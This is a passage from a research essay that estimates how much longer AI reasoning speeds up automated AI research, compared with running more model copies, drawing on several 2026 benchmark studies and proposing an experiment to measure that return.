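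Jaffe and Sherburn use each interpretation once in their own forecasts, which extrapolate the trend across successive models. When they put that trend into the AI Futures Model, where taste multiplies everything, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. When they use the model by Cunningham and colleagues, Jaffe and Sherburn count taste only as extra experiment compute. Software progress then sustains itself in a fully automated company if the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3. The condition becomes much harder to meet if a third of research spending still goes to human researchers.

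#### A rough estimate from the cost of Super-Think

The reported costs allow a rough estimate of θ for Opus 5.0. Super-Think cost about $400 a run, which was 42% more than Opus 5.5's $282 and 53% more than Opus 5.0 at maximum effort. Opus 5.0 therefore cost about $260 a run. Processor time accounts for $100 of that $260, leaving about $160 for all the AI models involved, including the coding agent.

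If all of the extra $140 went on the Researcher's reasoning, its reasoning bill rose at least 1.9-fold. The rise was larger if the Researcher had accounted for only part of the original $160. The table converts the 1.38-fold gain into θ for three possible shares of that $160. These illustrative calculations assume that reasoning tokens rose in proportion to the bill.

| Researcher's share of the original $160 | Rise in reasoning | Slope | θ if taste only stretches experiments | θ if taste multiplies all progress |
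|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 × | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Half | 2.7 × | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| A quarter | 4.4 × | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

A company gains by running fewer copies that reason for longer only while θ exceeds p, which is 0.3 in Davidson and Houlden's model. If taste only makes experiments more productive, θ is well below 0.3 in every row, and the company should run more copies. If taste multiplies all progress, θ is so close to 0.3 that we can't tell from the data whether longer reasoning or more copies is the better use of compute.

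The statistical uncertainty is larger than these differences. In the middle row, the interval on the 1.38-fold gain is consistent with slopes from −0.15 to 0.78. The gain from low to maximum effort is larger, at 2.2-fold. It implies a slope of 0.35 if maximum effort used ten times as many tokens as low effort, or 0.23 if it used thirty times as many. These token ratios are also assumptions.

The tasks may also overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because they are easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn did not vary the reasoning budget in this harder version, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning makes up for missing feedback or doesn't help without it.

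The models also did not produce very original work. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better ones combined known methods, some modified a method, and none contained a component new to the literature. Better taste in combining and modifying known methods could still make research much more efficient, but it is weaker evidence about whether longer reasoning would lead to new ideas.

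### Judging ideas without running them

A researcher in TasteVal finds out within hours whether an experiment worked, but a company choosing between research programmes may have to wait months to learn whether it chose well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, tests this kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

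An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the other models did about as well as guessing.

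Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats.

This is weak evidence that longer reasoning can improve judgement without new experiments. The rise from 48% to 60% comes from about 11 pairs, and each model's accuracy is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Because several models were tested, the largest improvement may also be partly luck. Extra effort generally helped less when Baig and colleagues asked models for their own opinion instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's.

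Estimating θ requires converting accuracy into research progress. Suppose a company always chooses between two proposals, one worth twice as much as the other. Raising its accuracy from 48% to 60% would increase the average value of its choices by about 8%. If that took ten times the tokens, θ would be 0.03. If the better proposal were worth ten times as much as the other, the gain would be 20% and θ would be 0.08. The proposals' values and the tenfold increase in tokens are assumptions. The gain could be much larger when choosing the best of a hundred proposals, but Baig and colleagues did not test that.

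Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with how long they reasoned. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, even though their instructions warned against this. On the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, hiding it raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points. This is more than Fable 5 gained from extra effort on the full test, though it was measured on far fewer pairs. If a model uses the wrong criterion, longer reasoning may only help it apply that criterion more carefully.

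Researchers' preferences are also an imperfect measure of research results, since the less popular proposal might have worked better. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ideas with what researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions of work published in 2026 but were much worse at matching its concrete approaches. This test rewards models for anticipating what researchers do, so a better idea that nobody pursued could score poorly.

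### Longer runs and larger bills

Several other studies give AI agents more time, tokens or money for a whole project. The extra resources let an agent make more decisions and run more experiments, as well as think longer about each one, so the results are weaker evidence about θ than they first appear.

In July 2026, METR published a study of agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement, then gave agents budgets of up to $10,000. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement, and above which a person would achieve more for the same money.

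METR put the horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The estimates depend heavily on what human progress costs. For Opus 4.8, the horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, as in the formula Q = 1 + ln b. But experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so an agent with ten times the budget could run far more experiments as well as reason for longer. Doubling the reasoning alone would have added only about 10–30% to the cost. A company with similar costs could afford longer reasoning even if θ were small, as long as it did not have to run fewer copies.

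*When Agents Slow Down* compares one long session with several shorter ones that cost the same in total. It ran four coding agents on fourteen open-ended problems, including machine-learning research, for up to 100 million tokens each. At first, many agents gained more from continuing a session than from starting again independently. Later they gained less from continuing than from a fresh start, so the remaining tokens were better used on another copy.

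On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. Independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so these leads equal the gains from using about 4.6 and 7.7 times as many tokens. An intermediate split also did best on the machine-learning tasks. Choosing such a split resembles choosing the reasoning budget at which θ equals p, but the parallel sessions work on the same problem without sharing results, whereas p describes a whole research workforce.

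The slowdown may also be due more to how agents manage their memory than to a limit on what more thinking can achieve. It began after an agent had summarised and discarded its earlier notes a few times to make room for new ones. The best human contestants on some of the same programming problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Agents with better memory might therefore use large budgets more effectively.

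Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found a similar pattern across 71 research and engineering tasks. As runs became about 2.5 to 3 times as long, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving fell from 83% to 48%. Dividing the log increase in scores by the log increase in time gives about 0.15. This ratio is not θ, because the agents had more time for everything, not only reasoning, and benchmark scores are not in units of software progress.

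The study is more useful for judging whether better models gain more from extra computation. Zheng and colleagues found that the abilities associated with a high final score differ from those associated with continued improvement. On formal mathematics tasks, the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started out similar and then diverged. Takeoff modelers should therefore not assume that all AI models gain equally from more computation, or that those with the best scores gain the most.

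Agents often make poor use of extra resources. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents attempting real AI research projects stopped improving after about nine hours and then used much of their compute on retries, debugging and near-duplicate experiments. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models through further training. An agent that drew on earlier experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as a simpler one and did better on easier tests. On a hard mathematics test, however, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent mostly used the extra tokens to refine its initial strategy.

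*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) comes closer to measuring θ because it varies the reasoning effort of two agents in a controlled experiment. Token use and the length of submitted code grew with effort, but performance appeared to improve on only some metrics. These results are consistent with a low θ for work the agents can already do competently. They don't show whether θ is higher for the less frequent decisions about what to work on.

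### An experiment that would settle θ

A better experiment would measure the pace of software progress directly, with no compute multiplier to interpret. Agents could have a month to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Suppose they cut it by 10% with the baseline reasoning budget and by 13% with ten times that budget. The larger cut is about 1.32 times the smaller one in logarithms, so software improved 1.32 times as fast and θ is 0.12.

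The experimenters would keep the trained model, tools, coding agent and experiment compute fixed. They would vary only the token budget for each research decision, for example at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the baseline, and record how many tokens the model actually used. Testing five budgets would show whether θ falls as the budget grows.

They would also have to vary the number of agents, because θ matters mainly in comparison with p. Ten cooperating agents with the baseline budget use about as many tokens as one agent with ten times the budget. With p at 0.3, the ten agents about double the pace, so longer reasoning is better only if it more than doubles it. The ten agents should share their results and divide up the work, because keeping the best of ten separate attempts would underestimate what a coordinated workforce can do.

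Some runs should let the agent think while experiments are running, and others should make it finish thinking first. Comparing the two would show how much of the benefit is lost to delay. Repeating the experiment with an older and a newer model would show whether θ rises as models improve. Some tasks should come without a scoring function, and the experimenters should check the winning methods on much larger models.

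A trial that needs less compute could reuse the experiments that Jaffe and Sherburn have already run. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise in the scores makes unavoidable. Repeating this with different reasoning budgets would need no new training runs. It would show whether longer reasoning helps a model predict results and so avoid some experiments, but it would not measure θ.

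The full experiment would need more tasks than any of these studies used to compare reasoning budgets. In the Super-Think comparison, six tasks gave an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, measuring θ to within 0.05 would take about 100 tasks when the largest budget is ten times the smallest, or about 25 when it is a hundred times the smallest. Running each of the 25 tasks six times at each of five budgets would take 750 runs and cost about $210,000 at Opus 5.5's average of $282 per run. The largest reasoning budgets, the comparison with multiple agents and month-long projects would add to that cost.
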